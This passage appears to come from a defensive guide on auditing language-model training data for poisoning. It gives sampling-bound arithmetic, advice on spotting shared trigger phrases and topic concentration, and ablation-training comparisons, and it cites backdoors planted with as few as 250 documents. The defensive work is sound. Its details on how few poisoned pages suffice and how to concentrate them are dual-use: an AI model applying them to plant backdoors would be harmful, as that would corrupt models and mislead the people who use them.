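Next to the fraction, a report should give the number of corrupted records and tokens, and the largest number that the audit could have missed. Suppose a developer checks 30,000 random documents from a collection of 100 million and finds nothing wrong. The usual 95% upper limit on the corrupted share is then 0.01%, or 10,000 documents, which is forty times the 250 that the gibberish backdoor needed. To bring the limit below 250, the developer would have to check about 1.2 million documents. For a fine-tuning set of 33,000 examples, checking around 3,000 would bring the limit below 32 examples.

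The token count matters because, as Anthropic points out, someone who is sure of getting one page into the training data could make that page longer.

The report should also describe what the corrupted records have in common, such as a phrase, a subject or a contributor, and compare them with the clean records on the same subject. Suppose 300 corrupted pages in a collection of a billion all concern one rare medicine, which only 200 clean pages mention. The corrupted fraction of the whole collection is 0.00003%, but 60% of the pages about that medicine come from the attacker, and the second figure is a much better guide to the likely harm. Clean records that resemble the poisoned ones but lack their shared phrase are also worth listing, because they may help the model learn that phrase as a trigger.

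If the budget allows, the defender should measure the effect directly by training one model on the full dataset and another on the same dataset without the suspect records, with several random starting points for each, and comparing them after all later fine-tuning. The suspect records must stay mixed with the rest of the data, because testing them alone could hide a backdoor like the one that produced German answers. The test prompts should include any phrase the suspect records share. If the defender hasn't found the trigger, the two models may behave identically in every test, so the report should state that the comparison can't rule out a backdoor.

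Such a comparison is realistic for a fine-tuning set but rarely for pretraining, where a single run can cost millions of dollars. Testing a smaller model instead can badly understate the danger. The agent backdoor succeeded seven times as often in a model with 4 billion parameters as in one with 600 million.
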